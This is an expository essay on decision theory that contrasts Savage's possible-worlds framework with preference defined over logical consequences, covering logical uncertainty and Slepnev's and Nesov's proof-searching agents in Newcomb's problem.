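# Preference over Logical Consequences Instead of Possible Worlds

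## Worlds, propositions and logical consequence

Decision theory studies how an agent, meaning any idealised chooser, should act given what it believes and wants. Most versions begin with a list of possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be, and assign each world a number for how good it would be. A less familiar approach begins with a description of the agent's situation and a definition of what the agent values. The agent's preferences then apply to whatever follows logically from the two. Possible worlds, if they appear at all, are something the agent infers. The idea belongs partly to philosophy and partly to mathematical logic, and it has two largely separate histories, one beginning with a philosopher's 1965 book and the other with a few blog posts from 2010.

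### Savage's scheme

The statistician Leonard Savage gave the standard approach its present form in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He distinguishes states, consequences and acts. A state is a way the world might be that lies outside the agent's control. A consequence is anything that might happen to the agent that the agent cares about. Gaifman and Liu (2018), in *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory*, describe an act as a function that assigns a consequence to every state. On this view, "take the umbrella" is just the pairing of rain with one consequence and dry weather with another.

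Suppose the agent gives each state s a probability P(s) and each consequence c a utility U(c), a number for how good it is. The expected utility of an act f is then the average of the utilities of its results, weighted by the probabilities of the states:

EU(f) = Σ P(s) · U(f(s))

The rule is to pick the act with the highest average. For example, an agent might think rain has probability 0.4, find carrying an umbrella a mild nuisance in any weather, and hate getting wet.

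| Act | Rain (probability 0.4) | Dry (probability 0.6) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Leave it | 0 | 10 | 6 |

Leaving the umbrella gives 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 10 = 6, so the agent takes it. If the probability of rain fell below 0.3, leaving it would be the better act.

Savage starts from an agent's ranking of acts. He proves a representation theorem: if the ranking satisfies seven postulates, there is a probability distribution over states and a utility scale for consequences such that the agent always ranks acts by expected utility. The probabilities and utilities then summarise the ranking. Gaifman and Liu doubt that anyone deliberates by starting from a ranking. In an example of Savage's, a man has five good eggs in a bowl and must decide whether to break a sixth, which may be rotten, into the same bowl or into a saucer first. He thinks about how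 likely the egg is to be rotten and how much he minds washing a saucer, and bases his preference on those judgments.

Whichever comes first, the scheme requires a complete list of mutually exclusive states and a result for every act in every state. Bradley (2015), in *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, shows how quickly this gets harder than in the umbrella table. Savage needs the value of a consequence to be the same in every state, so he makes consequences specific about everything that matters to the agent. The states must then be just as specific, since otherwise they would not determine the consequences. Getting wet is worse with a cold, or on the way to an interview, so "rain" has to split into rain with a cold, rain before an interview, and so on. Bradley's own example is health insurance. How much a given income is worth to someone depends on their health, and the effect of health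 varies with the help they can expect from friends, charities and the government. The table would have to include all of that. Savage also needs the probabilities of the states to be independent of the act, but people who buy insurance may take less care of themselves and so become more likely to fall ill.

Savage recognized this. He distinguished "grand-world" problems, which spell out everything relevant, from "small-world" problems like the umbrella table, and argued that a small-world table is adequate if it behaves enough like the grand-world table it simplifies. For decisions that don't fit such a table, Bradley calls the theory "not false, but inapplicable".

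Savage's proof also needs, for every consequence, a constant act that produces it in every state. The umbrella agent would need an act that gets it home dry and empty-handed in the rain, and the man with the eggs would need one that makes a good six-egg omelette out of five good eggs and a rotten one. Gaifman and Liu concede that he can perhaps imagine such an act, but he would also have to rank it alongside his real options. They prove that the demand is mostly unnecessary, since two constant acts of unequal value are enough if the theory is limited to acts with finitely many possible results. Their repair keeps the basic design, in which an act is a function defined on every state, and the theory still does not cover how an agent would work out the function's values.

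### Situations and propositions

Savage's states play the role of what philosophers call possible worlds. A possible world settles every question, from whether it rains in Leeds tomorrow to how many hairs Julius Caesar had on his head. A situation is a partial description of how things are. For example, "It is raining in Leeds and I have no umbrella" leaves almost everything else open. People face decisions in situations. Even the two columns of the umbrella table are, strictly speaking, situations, since it rains in many different worlds.

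A proposition is something that can be true or false and that an agent can believe or want, such as that it will rain or that I get home dry. One can treat either worlds or propositions as basic. If worlds are basic, a proposition is the set of worlds in which it is true, which is how Savage's "events" work. If propositions are basic, one builds worlds out of them. Gaifman and Liu point out that Frank Ramsey, who wrote on decisions nearly thirty years before Savage, can be read this way, with each world a consistent set of propositions to which no other can be added without contradiction. *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (Demski, 2020) goes further, drawing on the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker. It treats a world as an event that describes everything completely, and allows that there may be no such events, because it may always be possible to add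 detail to a description.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* (2025) traces the study of preference between propositions to Sören Halldén's *On the Logic of "Better"* (1957) and Georg Henrik von Wright's *The Logic of Preference* (1963). Both books add a symbol for "better than" to propositional logic and put it between sentences. Von Wright reads "the agent prefers p to q" as a claim about changes. Someone who has neither p nor q would rather gain p without q than q without p, and someone who has both would rather lose q than lose p. This reading doesn't require a ranking of complete worlds. Logicians later interpreted such statements using orderings of possible worlds, which became the usual method.

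### What follows from what

A proof is a finite series of statements, each of which is either an axiom or comes from earlier statements by a fixed rule. A theory is a set of axioms together with everything that can be proved from them. A statement is a logical consequence of some premises if it must be true whenever they are true. Kurt Gödel showed that in first-order logic, the standard formal language of "and", "not", "every" and "some", a statement can be proved from the axioms exactly when it is a logical consequence of them. However, the proof may be far too long for anyone to find, and the difference between what follows from the axioms and what an agent has derived will be important later.

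Logical consequence is different from causal effect. Rain causes the pavement to get wet, but it could rain and the pavement stay dry without contradiction, for example if someone had put up an awning. If two calculators in different cities both multiply correctly, and the first shows 391 for 17 × 23, it follows that the second will show 391 when someone enters the same multiplication. Neither machine affects the other. The link is purely logical, and it is as reliable as any causal link could be.

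Classical decision theory assumes that agents see all such links. Bradley calls an agent logically omniscient if it believes every logical truth and accepts every logical consequence of its attitudes. Savage explicitly gives his idealised person unlimited powers of deduction, and remarks in a footnote that such a person should know the answer to every decidable mathematical question. Gaifman and Liu explain that theorists assume this because subjective probability is meant to measure a lack of empirical knowledge, not a failure to draw conclusions from what one already knows.

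Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about a statement that the agent's knowledge already settles. Consider the digit of pi in decimal place 10^100, a position so remote that nobody has computed it. The definition of pi fixes the digit, but a sensible person who knows the definition will still give it about one chance in ten of being 7, and will refuse to pay 2 for a bet that returns 10 if it is. Savage's table cannot represent this attitude. The digit is the same in every possible world, so the idealised agent gives "the digit is 7" a probability of either one or zero.

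Defining propositions as sets of worlds makes the difficulty worse. If the digit is 7, then "the digit is 7" and "2 + 2 = 4" are both true in every world, so they are the same proposition, and nobody could doubt one without doubting the other. Defining preference directly on sentences avoids this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dirk van Dalen (1974) assigned each sentence a measure of goodness and at first let logically equivalent sentences have different values. He called the result "irrational semantics", which suggests that he did not consider it rational. He then added a separate condition to make the values of equivalent sentences equal. So a logic of preference can be consistent even for agents who miss equivalences, though how such agents ought to choose is a harder question.

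### The proposal

In the simplest form of the proposal, the agent has axioms that describe its situation and define what it values. Without being given a list of worlds or a table of results, it derives what it can from these axioms, in particular statements about how much value there will be if it takes one action or another. It then takes the action with the highest derived value.

The umbrella case fits this fairly easily. Suppose the description includes the 0.4 chance of rain and the facts about who gets wet when, and value is defined as the weighted average used above. Then "if I take the umbrella, the value is 7" and "if I leave it, the value is 6" both follow, so the agent can derive the values in the last column of the table. Without the chance of rain, the second statement no longer follows, and the agent could derive only that leaving the umbrella yields either 10 or 0. Deduction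 alone therefore does not replace probability, and anyone who adopts the proposal has to say where the probabilities come from.

Decision theorists usually explain how an agent finds the consequences of its choices by giving it a table or a map of causes, and explain what it values by giving it a utility function over worlds. Preference over logical consequences is attractive because it might explain both in the same way, as working out what definitions imply. Vladimir Nesov's *Controlling Constant Programs* (2010) makes this connection most directly. It argues that an agent can recover the alternatives it does not take from its description of the actual environment. The alternatives need no separate specification, and so neither do their utilities: "it's sufficient to specify the utility of actual environment." One could accept the claim about alternatives but resist the claim about utilities,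 since an agent might derive all the consequences of its choices by proof and still care about them because of an ordinary utility function over worlds.

The 2010 work came out of discussions on LessWrong, a website for essays on rationality and artificial intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky had suggested, in his timeless decision theory, that a decision can control the environment at more points than the agent's own location, for instance through somebody's accurate prediction of it. In Wei Dai's updateless decision theory, the agent inferred such connections for itself, using a "mathematical intuition module" that Dai left unspecified. *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (Slepnev 2010) gave a definite procedure for this inference, a search for formal proofs about what follows from each possible action. Slepnev says he was building on Nesov's idea of "ambient control", and Nesov credits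 Slepnev with showing that it could work. Slepnev's agent maximises the number that a fixed program returns. In the discussion under the post, Nesov proposed treating that program as a first version of the agent's preference, and then letting any logical theory take its place. *Ambient Decision Theory*, a short wiki entry by Nesov and others, summarises the approach as updateless decision theory with first-order logic in place of Dai's module.

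Jeffrey had reached a related view much earlier, for different reasons. According to Bradley, Jeffrey noticed that the line between states and consequences depends on the person, since rain is a state to a farmer but a consequence to a shaman who performs a rain dance. He therefore made propositions the objects of both belief and desire. Demski revived this theory in 2020 as an argument against utility functions over worlds. Jeffrey's agent assigns numbers to propositions, whereas Slepnev's and Nesov's agents look for proofs, and neither line of work grew out of the other. No canonical text sets out the whole view, but the fullest formal statement is in Nesov's September 2010 post and its sequel the following month.

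## How an agent derives the consequences of its own choice

In Savage's scheme, the agent stands outside the table and picks a row. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls agents of this kind "dualistic" because they exist outside their environment and interact with it only at set points. The choice is harder to make sense of when the description of the situation includes the agent, because a full enough description settles what the agent will do. Dai, Slepnev and Nesov treated the agent as one part of a larger computation and tried to explain how it could still have a choice.

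### Choosing the output of a computation

Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) starts with an agent that is a program, S. It has access to its own code, receives an input containing all its memories and observations, and must return an output. If S returns Y instead of Z, the most direct effects are on programs that call S with that input, which will receive Y and run differently from then on. Dai calls these effects the computational consequences of the choice.

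Dai then includes programs that never call S but call a different routine that always returns the same output as S. How such a program runs also depends on the choice, much as two calculators show the same answer to the same problem. The match can be partial, since a routine might return only the first bit of S's output, or agree with S on some inputs and not others. Dai calls these the logical consequences of the choice. Yudkowsky's *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, also from 2009, summarizes his own theory in similar terms, saying that the agent chooses as though it controlled the logical output of an abstract computation.

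To get from programs to ordinary decisions, Dai treats the physical universe as a program that contains S. The agent may not know which program its universe is, so it has a list of candidates and a utility function U over their execution histories, which are complete records of how the programs run. For each possible output Y it forms a probability distribution P_Y over combinations of histories E. It then returns the output with the highest value of

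V(Y) = Σ P_Y(E) · U(E)

This looks like Savage's formula, but P_Y expresses logical uncertainty, the kind one has about a remote digit of pi, because each program on the list already fixes its own history. U accounts for uncertainty about which program is the real universe by weighting the programs. The agent doesn't change these weights after an observation, which is why people call the theory updateless.

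Nearly all the difficulty is in P_Y, which Dai leaves to the unspecified "mathematical intuition" module. He describes expected utility as a placeholder until somebody finds the right way to handle mathematical uncertainty. He also leaves open how to translate preferences about the physical world into preferences about programs. An execution history is as complete as a possible world, so Dai's agent still values something like possible worlds. His advance was to have the agent infer the link between its act and the outcome.

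### Newcomb's problem as a program

The standard test for such theories is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick introduced to philosophers in a 1969 essay, as David Schmidtz and Sarah Wright recount in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*. A player sees a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1 million or nothing. She may take only the opaque box or both boxes. A predictor with an excellent record has already put the million in the opaque box if it expected her to take only that box, or left it empty if it expected her to take both.

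One argument is that people who take one box almost always leave with $1 million, so the agent should take one. The other is that the million is already in the box or it isn't, and either way she gets $1,000 more by taking both. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, 39% favoured taking both boxes and 31% favoured taking one.

Slepnev wrote the problem as a few lines of code. The version here follows a variant in *Controlling Constant Programs*, with the names changed. The agent returns 1 to take only the opaque box and 2 to take both.

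```
def world():
    transparent = 1000
    opaque = 0 if predictor() == 2 else 1000000
    if agent() == 2:
        return transparent + opaque
    return opaque
```

This program takes no input, so its code, including the code of the two programs it calls, determines the single number it returns. In Slepnev's original, the world program calls agent() twice, once for the prediction and once for the actual choice. Nesov replaced the prediction call with a separate program that computes the same output as the agent but can otherwise differ from it.

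### The search for proofs

The agent in Slepnev's *What a reduction of “could” could look like* has the source code of both the world program and itself. It searches all formal proofs up to some maximum length in a theory such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, which are strong enough to prove facts about programs. It collects every proved statement of the form "if agent() = A, then world() = U", then returns the A paired with the largest U.

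For the program above, the agent first needs to prove from the two pieces of code that predictor() = agent(). The rest is short:

1. Suppose agent() = 1. Then predictor() = 1, so the opaque box contains 1,000,000. The agent takes only that box, so world() = 1,000,000.
2. Suppose agent() = 2. Then predictor() = 2, so the opaque box contains 0. The agent takes both, so world() = 1,000 + 0 = 1,000.

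The agent derives two consequence statements, "if agent() = 1, then world() = 1,000,000" and "if agent() = 2, then world() = 1,000". The first has the larger value for world(), so the agent returns 1 and world() returns 1,000,000.

The agent reads the world program's code as text and reasons about it, but never runs it. If it did, world() would call agent(), which would run world() again, and the process would never end. The proof search always stops because there are only finitely many proofs below the length limit. Slepnev suggests that the agent could act at random or return zero if the search finds nothing useful.

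Nesov calls consequence statements "moral arguments" because proving them justifies an action. The agent returns 1 because it is programmed to act on the best consequence it has proved. It doesn't deduce this action from the two statements, which don't imply that agent() = 1.

The predictor in this example is perfect, whereas Nozick's was only almost certain to be right. With a fallible predictor, the agent cannot prove that the two outputs match, so the derivation fails at its first step. As in the umbrella case, one could fix this by building the error rate into the definition of value. If the prediction matches the choice with probability 0.99 and value is the weighted average, the agent can derive a value of 990,000 for taking one box and 11,000 for taking both. But someone has to specify the 0.99, because a proof search cannot supply it.

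### Explicit and derived dependence

A reader of Slepnev's post suggested using substitution instead of proof search. The agent would put 1 wherever the world program calls agent(), run the program, do the same with 2, and pick whichever gives more. This works for Slepnev's original program, and Slepnev conceded that his algorithm adds little on such problems. Substitution fails when the predictor is a different program from the agent, because it then changes the choice but not the prediction.

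Nesov makes the point with a third version of the program, world(action), in which the agent's choice arrives as a parameter. This looks like a helpful clarification, since the problem now states exactly where the choice enters. An agent that relies on the parameter, though, will consider the predictor's output as a fixed unknown and see this:

| Action passed to world | Predictor returns 1 | Predictor returns 2 |
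|---|---|---|
| 1 (opaque box only) | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| 2 (both boxes) | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

The second row is better by 1,000 in each column, so the agent takes both boxes. But the predictor computes the same output as the agent, so only the top-left and bottom-right cells can occur, and the agent ends up with 1,000. The table's payoffs are correct, but the agent mistakenly assumes that the dependence shown explicitly in the problem is the only one, and overlooks the link between its choice and the prediction.

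Nesov concludes that the problem statement shouldn't include dependence on the agent. Given a problem with an action parameter, he would put agent() back in place of the parameter, forget where it went, and have the agent work out every dependence from the resulting program. When a commenter on Slepnev's post wrote the payoff for each action into the axioms, Nesov replied that the agent is supposed to infer such statements from definitions that don't mention them, and that finding them is most of the work of deciding.

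Slepnev applies the idea to copies of the agent in the discussion of *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, his 2011 sequel. Nobody tells the agent where its copies are in the world program. If someone scrambles the code into a different but provably equivalent program, the agent can still prove the equivalence and win. This is an advantage over a table or a map of causes, both of which require somebody to have found the dependences already. But the agent must find them itself, which is hard because there is no general method for deciding whether two arbitrary programs compute the same output.

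*Difference between CDT and ADT/UDT as constant programs*, a 2012 post, contrasts ambient and updateless agents with causal decision theory (CDT), which judges acts by what they cause. The post describes an agent with one module that runs pieces of code and another that looks for proofs that two pieces of code return the same value. Without the second module, the agent can't find out what the predictor returns, because simulating a program like itself leads to an endless regress. If the agent gives probability q to the prediction "one box", taking one box is worth q × 1,000,000 and taking both is worth 1,000 more, whatever q is, so it takes both. With the second module, the agent proves that its output matches the predictor's and takes one box.

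This is a neat model of one kind of program, but it doesn't describe the philosophers who favour taking both boxes. They know the predictor is reliable but deny that its reliability is relevant to what one should do, and no extra proof would change their minds.

### Why the other option looks possible

The agent in the example returns 1, so "agent() = 2" is false. In ordinary logic, a conditional with a false premise is true whatever its conclusion. So "if agent() = 2, then world() = 1,000" and "if agent() = 2, then world() = 10,000,000" are both true. If the agent relied on all true conditionals, it would have no basis for choosing.

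The agent relies on the implications it can prove, and it will never find two that conflict about the same action, provided the theory proves only truths. Suppose it could prove both that agent() = 2 implies world() = 1,000 and that agent() = 2 implies world() = 2,000. A program can't return two different numbers, so agent() = 2 would imply a contradiction, and the theory would prove that agent() ≠ 2. Since anything follows from a contradiction, the theory would also prove that agent() = 2 implies world() = 10,000,000. If the length limit left room for that last proof, the search would find it, and the agent would return 2 to get the 10,000,000. The theory's proof that agent() ≠ 2 would then have proved something false.

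People can follow this argument and conclude that the agent takes one box, but the agent can't, even though it has the same code. To rule out a later proof that two boxes yield ten million, it would have to assume that its own theory is consistent, and Gödel showed that a consistent theory of this strength cannot prove its own consistency. The agent therefore has a consequence for each action but cannot tell which premise is false, that it takes one box or that it takes two.

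As a result, "I take both boxes and get 1,000" looks to the agent like a possible outcome, but it is impossible because the code fixes the output at 1,000,000. Nesov proposes that the alternatives in a decision are sets of conclusions drawn from a premise that the agent can't yet refute.

A commenter on Slepnev's post pointed out that the argument shows only that the agent gets what it proved for the action it takes. It doesn't show that the agent would have got 1,000 by taking both boxes, and it's unclear what that could mean beyond the search finding such a proof. On this account, people who make a choice are comparing proofs, though most think they are comparing real alternatives. A more practical problem is that the search can find a useless proof about an action before a useful one.

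### Control and the objection from determinism

Nesov calls the agent's relation to the world program ambient control. An agent controls a quantity in this sense if it can derive different values for that quantity from different assumptions about its own action, and then makes one of those assumptions true by acting. The agent's location doesn't matter, so in Newcomb's problem the agent controls the predictor's output as much as its own, and through the predictor's output it controls the contents of the opaque box.

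Nesov argues that the agent can control what world() returns even though the code fixes that output. The agent knows some facts and can derive others, but usually not enough to work out the output directly. It normally can't infer whether statements about its own decision are true either, but it settles whether they are true by deciding. The output is fixed partly because the agent deliberates as it does. Similarly, a student still has reason to revise if her exam result is already determined, because whether she revises is part of what determines it.

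In *AI cooperation in practice*, Slepnev, writing as Cousin it, describes an earlier program whose output is fixed but depends on the program's reasoning about that output. The program searches for a proof, up to some length limit, that it returns 1, and returns 1 if it finds one. Otherwise it tries the same with 2 and then 3, and if those fail it returns 0. He argues that it returns 1, by a theorem of Martin Löb's. The theorem says that if a theory proves that a statement is true provided it is provable, then the theory proves the statement. The program's rule guarantees this condition for "I return 1", so with a high enough length limit the proof exists and the program finds it. The program returns 1 only because it tries 1 first, whereas the decision-making agent compares utilities.

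I think the reply to the objection from determinism succeeds, but it leaves the older dispute over Newcomb's problem untouched.

Someone who takes both boxes can accept both consequence statements and still say that a choice should depend on what it causes. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critique of a later theory in Yudkowsky's line of work, defends this view for a variant in which both boxes are transparent. It argues that taking both is rational because it guarantees $1,000 more, even though most people who do so leave with only $1,000 and almost everyone who takes one box leaves with $1 million. On this view, one-boxers may end up richer, but that doesn't show they chose well.

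The same disagreement came up in terms of physics in the comments on Slepnev's post. A commenter called Benja described "physical" counterfactuals, which start from the state of the world at the moment of decision, change only what the agent decides, and follow the laws of nature from there. He had once thought that this was enough for a theory of choice, but gave it up because of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In that game, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. If the players are exact physical copies, changing one copy's decision leaves the other's as it was, so using this method, each copy defects and both do worse than if they had cooperated. An agent that derives consequences from the code finds that the copies must choose alike, so it cooperates.

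This success is limited. Slepnev thought that even slightly unequal payoffs would break his algorithm, because the two players would no longer face the same problem. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) later used provability logic, a formal logic of what a theory can prove, to study programs that can read one another's source code. The method also assumes that the world responds only to what the agent returns. If the world program can inspect the agent's code and penalise it for reasoning in a certain way, no agent can do well in every world.

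Another commenter, torekp, wanted to keep physical counterfactuals and add logical ones where they help. He argued that people have no access to their own source code, and that a person can suppose first that she does A and then that she does B without contradiction. She can also rarely deduce what would follow, because she lacks the exact starting conditions and the time to calculate. In principle, a derivation from a complete world program would include ordinary physical effects as well as the predictor's forecast. But nobody has such a program, so torekp's point holds for most human decisions.

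## Preference as a definition of utility

The world program in Slepnev's model both describes the environment and returns a number that measures how good the result is. Slepnev mentions in the discussion of *What a reduction of “could” could look like* that he had originally named the program utility(). Nesov's October 2010 sequel to *Controlling Constant Programs* develops the second role. It replaces the program with axioms that define a single value, the utility that actually results, and calls those axioms the agent's preference.

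### The agent and its preference as axioms

Nesov starts with a background theory S in first-order logic, which could be Peano arithmetic or ZFC, the standard axioms for set theory. He adds two names to its language, A for the action the agent actually takes and U for the utility that actually results. A set of axioms called AX defines A, and another called UX defines U. Nesov identifies the agent with AX and the preference with UX.

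In Newcomb's problem, AX defines A as the number that agent() returns, and UX defines U as the number that world() returns. In general, neither set mentions the symbol that the other defines. Nesov points out in a comment on Slepnev's post that the world program need not call agent() at all, because the choice, like the prediction, could come from a separate program that the agent can prove equivalent to itself.

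The agent searches for proofs, from S, AX and UX together, of consequence statements of the form

A = X ⇒ U = Y

where the arrow means "if … then". It performs the X that it has paired with the largest Y.

X and Y come from fixed lists of expressions, which the agent recognises as text. Nesov imagines an agent that pulls its second lever when it selects "5" or "2+2" but has no action attached to "4", even though 2+2 and 4 are the same number. The symbol A is also not on the list of actions, because "perform A" would not specify an action and the provable statement "A = A ⇒ U = U" would not help the agent choose.

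The agent never runs the definition of U, so the definition doesn't have to be a program. It can use any axioms, and U could be a real number or an infinite set as long as the agent can rank the possible values. Nesov's agent can therefore value things that no program produces, whereas Dai's valued the histories of running programs. A commenter gave the example of Newton's laws, which he said are not computable. An agent can still state them in set theory and use them to prove the conservation of energy. The definition of A can be equally indirect if it is correct, but the agent itself must be a program, because something has to carry out the search and act.

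### Why the agent must not know its action or its utility

In the Newcomb example, U is 1,000,000. Replacing UX with the axiom "U = 1,000,000" would define the same number, but the new axiom would be useless for making the decision because it implies that every action yields 1,000,000. Nesov describes this difference using Gottlob Frege's distinction between an expression's sense and its denotation, the thing it refers to. "The number world() returns" and "1,000,000" have the same denotation, but only the first shows how the number depends on what the agent does.

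Knowing the values outright would in fact do harm. Take an agent with a consistent theory that has proved A = 2 and still has time to search:

1. A = 2 rules out A = 1, and anything follows from a refuted premise, so the agent can prove A = 1 ⇒ U = 10,000,000.
2. This beats anything it has proved about action 2, so it performs action 1.
3. S can prove the result of any computation that finishes. The agent's own run is such a computation, and AX defines A as its result, so the theory proves A = 1.
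4. The theory now proves both A = 1 and A = 2, which contradicts the assumption that it is consistent.

A commenter questioned this argument because the agent's theory contains no rule for deriving "A = 1" from a promising consequence statement. The argument doesn't need such a rule, since the agent's program acts on the statement from outside the theory, and "A = 1" becomes a theorem because AX describes that program.

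Knowing U leads to the same problem less directly. Suppose the agent has proved U = 1,000 and then proves A = 1 ⇒ U = 500. Then A = 1 implies both U = 1,000 and U = 500, a contradiction, so A = 1 also implies U = 10,000,000. The agent performs action 1, and U would have to be both 1,000 and 500. An agent that knows U can therefore avoid inconsistency only if it never derives a different value of U for any action, in which case it has no reason to prefer one action to another.

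Both arguments depend on the agent having time left to use what it knows. Nesov doesn't formalise this condition, and he lists it first among his open problems. The limit on the agent's proof search could be a maximum number of steps, a clock, or a set of statements that end the search as soon as the agent proves one. Some limit is essential, because without one the agent would go on to prove everything that follows from its axioms, including which action it takes.

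### Recovering worlds and utility functions

Nesov did not want to discard possible worlds and utility functions. He wanted to show that the agent produces them by reasoning.

He distinguishes possible outcomes, which are all the results on the agent's list, from possible worlds, which are the outcomes that appear in statements the agent has proved. In Newcomb's problem, any whole number of dollars might be a possible outcome, but the only possible worlds are 1,000,000 and 1,000. The results 0 and 1,001,000, which appear in a table that treats the prediction as fixed, never arise.

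These are much less detailed than possible worlds in the usual sense. If outcomes are numbers, a "world" of 1,000 doesn't specify whether it is raining. There is also at most one world for each action, and all but one are inconsistent with the code, though only a reasoner with more time than the agent could discover this. Nesov recovers the set of alternatives the agent needs for this decision, but not the space of complete possibilities on which Savage defined probability.

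His utility function is also unusual, because it assigns numbers to actions. A function F qualifies if it meets two conditions:

- the agent can prove F(A) = U;
- for each possible action X, the agent can prove F(X) = Z for some specific value Z on its list.

Given such a function, every consequence statement follows by substitution. If A = X, then U = F(A) = F(X) = Z. In Newcomb's problem, F(1) = 1,000,000 and F(2) = 1,000. Without the condition about specific values, a function that returned U for every action would qualify, but it wouldn't help an agent that doesn't know U.

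Nesov argues that a given agent and preference have only one utility function. Suppose F and G both qualify but differ for some action X. The agent can then prove two conflicting consequence statements, A = X ⇒ U = F(X) and A = X ⇒ U = G(X). As with Slepnev's agent, this can't happen if the theory is consistent and the agent has time to combine the two proofs, so F and G must agree on every possible action.

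This result depends on the limits of what the agent can prove. The full theory, which includes everything that follows from the axioms, proves A = 1. It therefore refutes A = 2 without using F or G, so a contradiction that follows from A = 2 doesn't count against a function. If "the agent can prove" is replaced with "the full theory proves", any function with the value 1,000,000 at action 1 meets both conditions, whatever its value at action 2.

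One of these rivals is the function G, where G(x) is the amount in the opaque box, as the predictor actually filled it, plus 1,000 if x is 2. The agent can prove G(A) = U, because G is the world program with the choice as a parameter. It can't prove a value for G(1) or G(2), because that would require knowing the prediction, and therefore its own action. G therefore fails Nesov's test. In the full theory G passes, with G(1) = 1,000,000 and G(2) = 1,001,000, and maximizing it means taking both boxes.

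The agent can also prove that G(2) is exactly 1,000 more than G(1), which is the whole argument for taking both boxes. Nesov's definition excludes G only because it requires specific values and ignores differences. People who take both boxes have no reason to accept that requirement, so the uniqueness argument gives them no reason to change their minds. It does show that an agent built to Nesov's specification won't have to choose between two conflicting utility functions.

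Once the agent has proved its set of consequence statements, M, it no longer needs UX. AX determines A, and M gives the utility for that A, so S, AX and M define U just as well as S, AX and UX did. A reader asked what this adds, given that the agent reasons from UX. Nesov replied that the substitution makes the purpose of the reasoning clear. The agent begins with utility and action defined separately and ends with utility expressed in terms of action. The substitution works for only one decision, because M covers a handful of actions by one program. An agent with different options would have to go back to UX.

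### One principle for choices and values

In ordinary decision theory a preference is a comparison. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains that an agent prefers one option to another if it takes it to be more desirable or choice-worthy. UX doesn't compare anything. It defines one value, and a ranking of actions appears only when the agent has worked out how that value depends on what it does. The claim that a single principle covers both choices and values has three premises:

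1. An agent can value anything that axioms can define.
2. The agent can derive the consequences of its actions from the definitions of A and U.
3. Worlds that don't come about need no values of their own.

Nesov generalises ambient control to support the premise about valuing anything definable. In ambient control, the agent controls the output of a fixed program by being part of what determines it. The same applies to any definition that determines a value, even if what it defines has no location and doesn't change over time. The wiki entry by Nesov and others describes this as controlling which mathematical structure a fixed definition defines. But the agent can't control everything it values. If UX sets U equal to a remote digit of pi, the digit is the same whichever action the agent takes.

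Some people find this use of "control" strained. In an earlier LessWrong exchange, a critic said that closing one eye changes whether his number of open eyes is odd or even, but he wouldn't ordinarily say he controls an abstract function. Nesov answered that the role of control in decision theory is to present the results of possible choices for evaluation, so the notion has to cover abstractions if an agent can value them. This is a fair reply about the word, but it doesn't settle whether such values are sensible. The formalism also doesn't specify where UX comes from, which is a serious gap for people, who have no list of axioms for what they want.

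The procedure is most fragile in its premise that the agent can derive consequences. In *Consequentialist Formal Systems* (2012), Nesov returned to the symbols A and U and conceded that an enemy could supply a formally correct proof that leads the agent to take any action, whatever its preference. The agent's behaviour therefore depends on which proofs it encounters and in what order, as well as on UX.

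The premise about worlds that don't come about is from *Controlling Constant Programs*, which treats the apparent value of the alternatives as a by-product of the consequence statements. The premise is true in the sense that UX defines one number, but the world program that defines this number contains two instructions that don't apply in the actual run. One leaves the opaque box empty if the prediction is 2, and the other adds the transparent box's 1,000 if the choice is 2. Without them, world() would still return 1,000,000, but the agent could no longer prove that taking both boxes yields 1,000.

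A preference can be defined without listing alternative worlds and their values, but the definition needs rules general enough to cover them. This can save work, because a short rule may cover more cases than anyone could list. Whoever writes the definition still has to put the information about alternatives into it.

If all three premises hold, the agent can learn both what its actions lead to and how good the results are by proving theorems from definitions. But a traditional decision theorist could write UX as "U = u(w)", where w is the actual world and u is an ordinary utility function over worlds, and let the agent derive consequences as before. Nesov says that his notion of preference subsumes the traditional ones, and this is one way it can. The formalism gives choices and values a common format, but because it accommodates utility functions over worlds so easily, it can't show that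 they are the wrong account of what agents value, and dropping worlds needs a separate argument.

### One exact result for each action

Each consequence statement gives an action one exact utility. The formalism doesn't include probability, so handling lotteries requires a UX that already defines utility as a weighted average. If the umbrella problem doesn't specify a probability of rain, the agent cannot use "leaving it yields either 10 or 0", because that isn't a statement of the form A = X ⇒ U = Y. It would take the umbrella because that is the only action with a proved utility, and it would do the same if taking it yielded 1 instead of 7.

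If the agent attaches probabilities to the consequence statements and takes the action with the highest expected value, it can still choose badly, as a commenter on Slepnev's post showed. Suppose the world program returns 1,000 for action 1 and 5 for anything else. A malicious source of probabilities assigns 99% to "if I take action 1, utility is 1" and 99% to "if I take action 2, utility is 5". The agent takes action 2 and gets 5. Both statements are then true, the first because its premise is false, so scoring the source by its confidence in false statements would reveal no fault. A theory of choice under uncertainty needs some further standard for the probabilities assigned to the consequences of actions the agent won't take.

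### Which definition is the preference?

Many different programs can return the same result in all cases. A commenter on Slepnev's post argued that it would therefore be better to define preferences over the function these programs compute than over the programs themselves. With limited time, an agent may prove a useful fact about one program and miss the corresponding fact about an equivalent one. Two agents that apparently want the same thing could then act differently because the programs they care about are written differently.

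Nesov replied that the world program takes no input, so it computes only one number. The agent has to discover the function the commenter had in mind, from actions to utilities. Nesov added that only the number's definition matters, not its value, and suggested defining it by a logical theory instead of a program. The commenter asked whether he meant a deductively closed set of sentences, one that already contains everything provable from it. The commenter liked that this removed much of the arbitrariness, since two sets of axioms with the same consequences would be the same preference. Nesov left open which deductive system to use.

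However, closing the theory under deduction removes a distinction the agent needs. S can prove that world() returns 1,000,000, so given S, "U is the number world() returns" and "U = 1,000,000" have the same consequences. As closed theories they would be the same preference, yet only the first guides the agent's choice. The preference therefore has to be the axioms as written, and the commenter's original complaint still applies.

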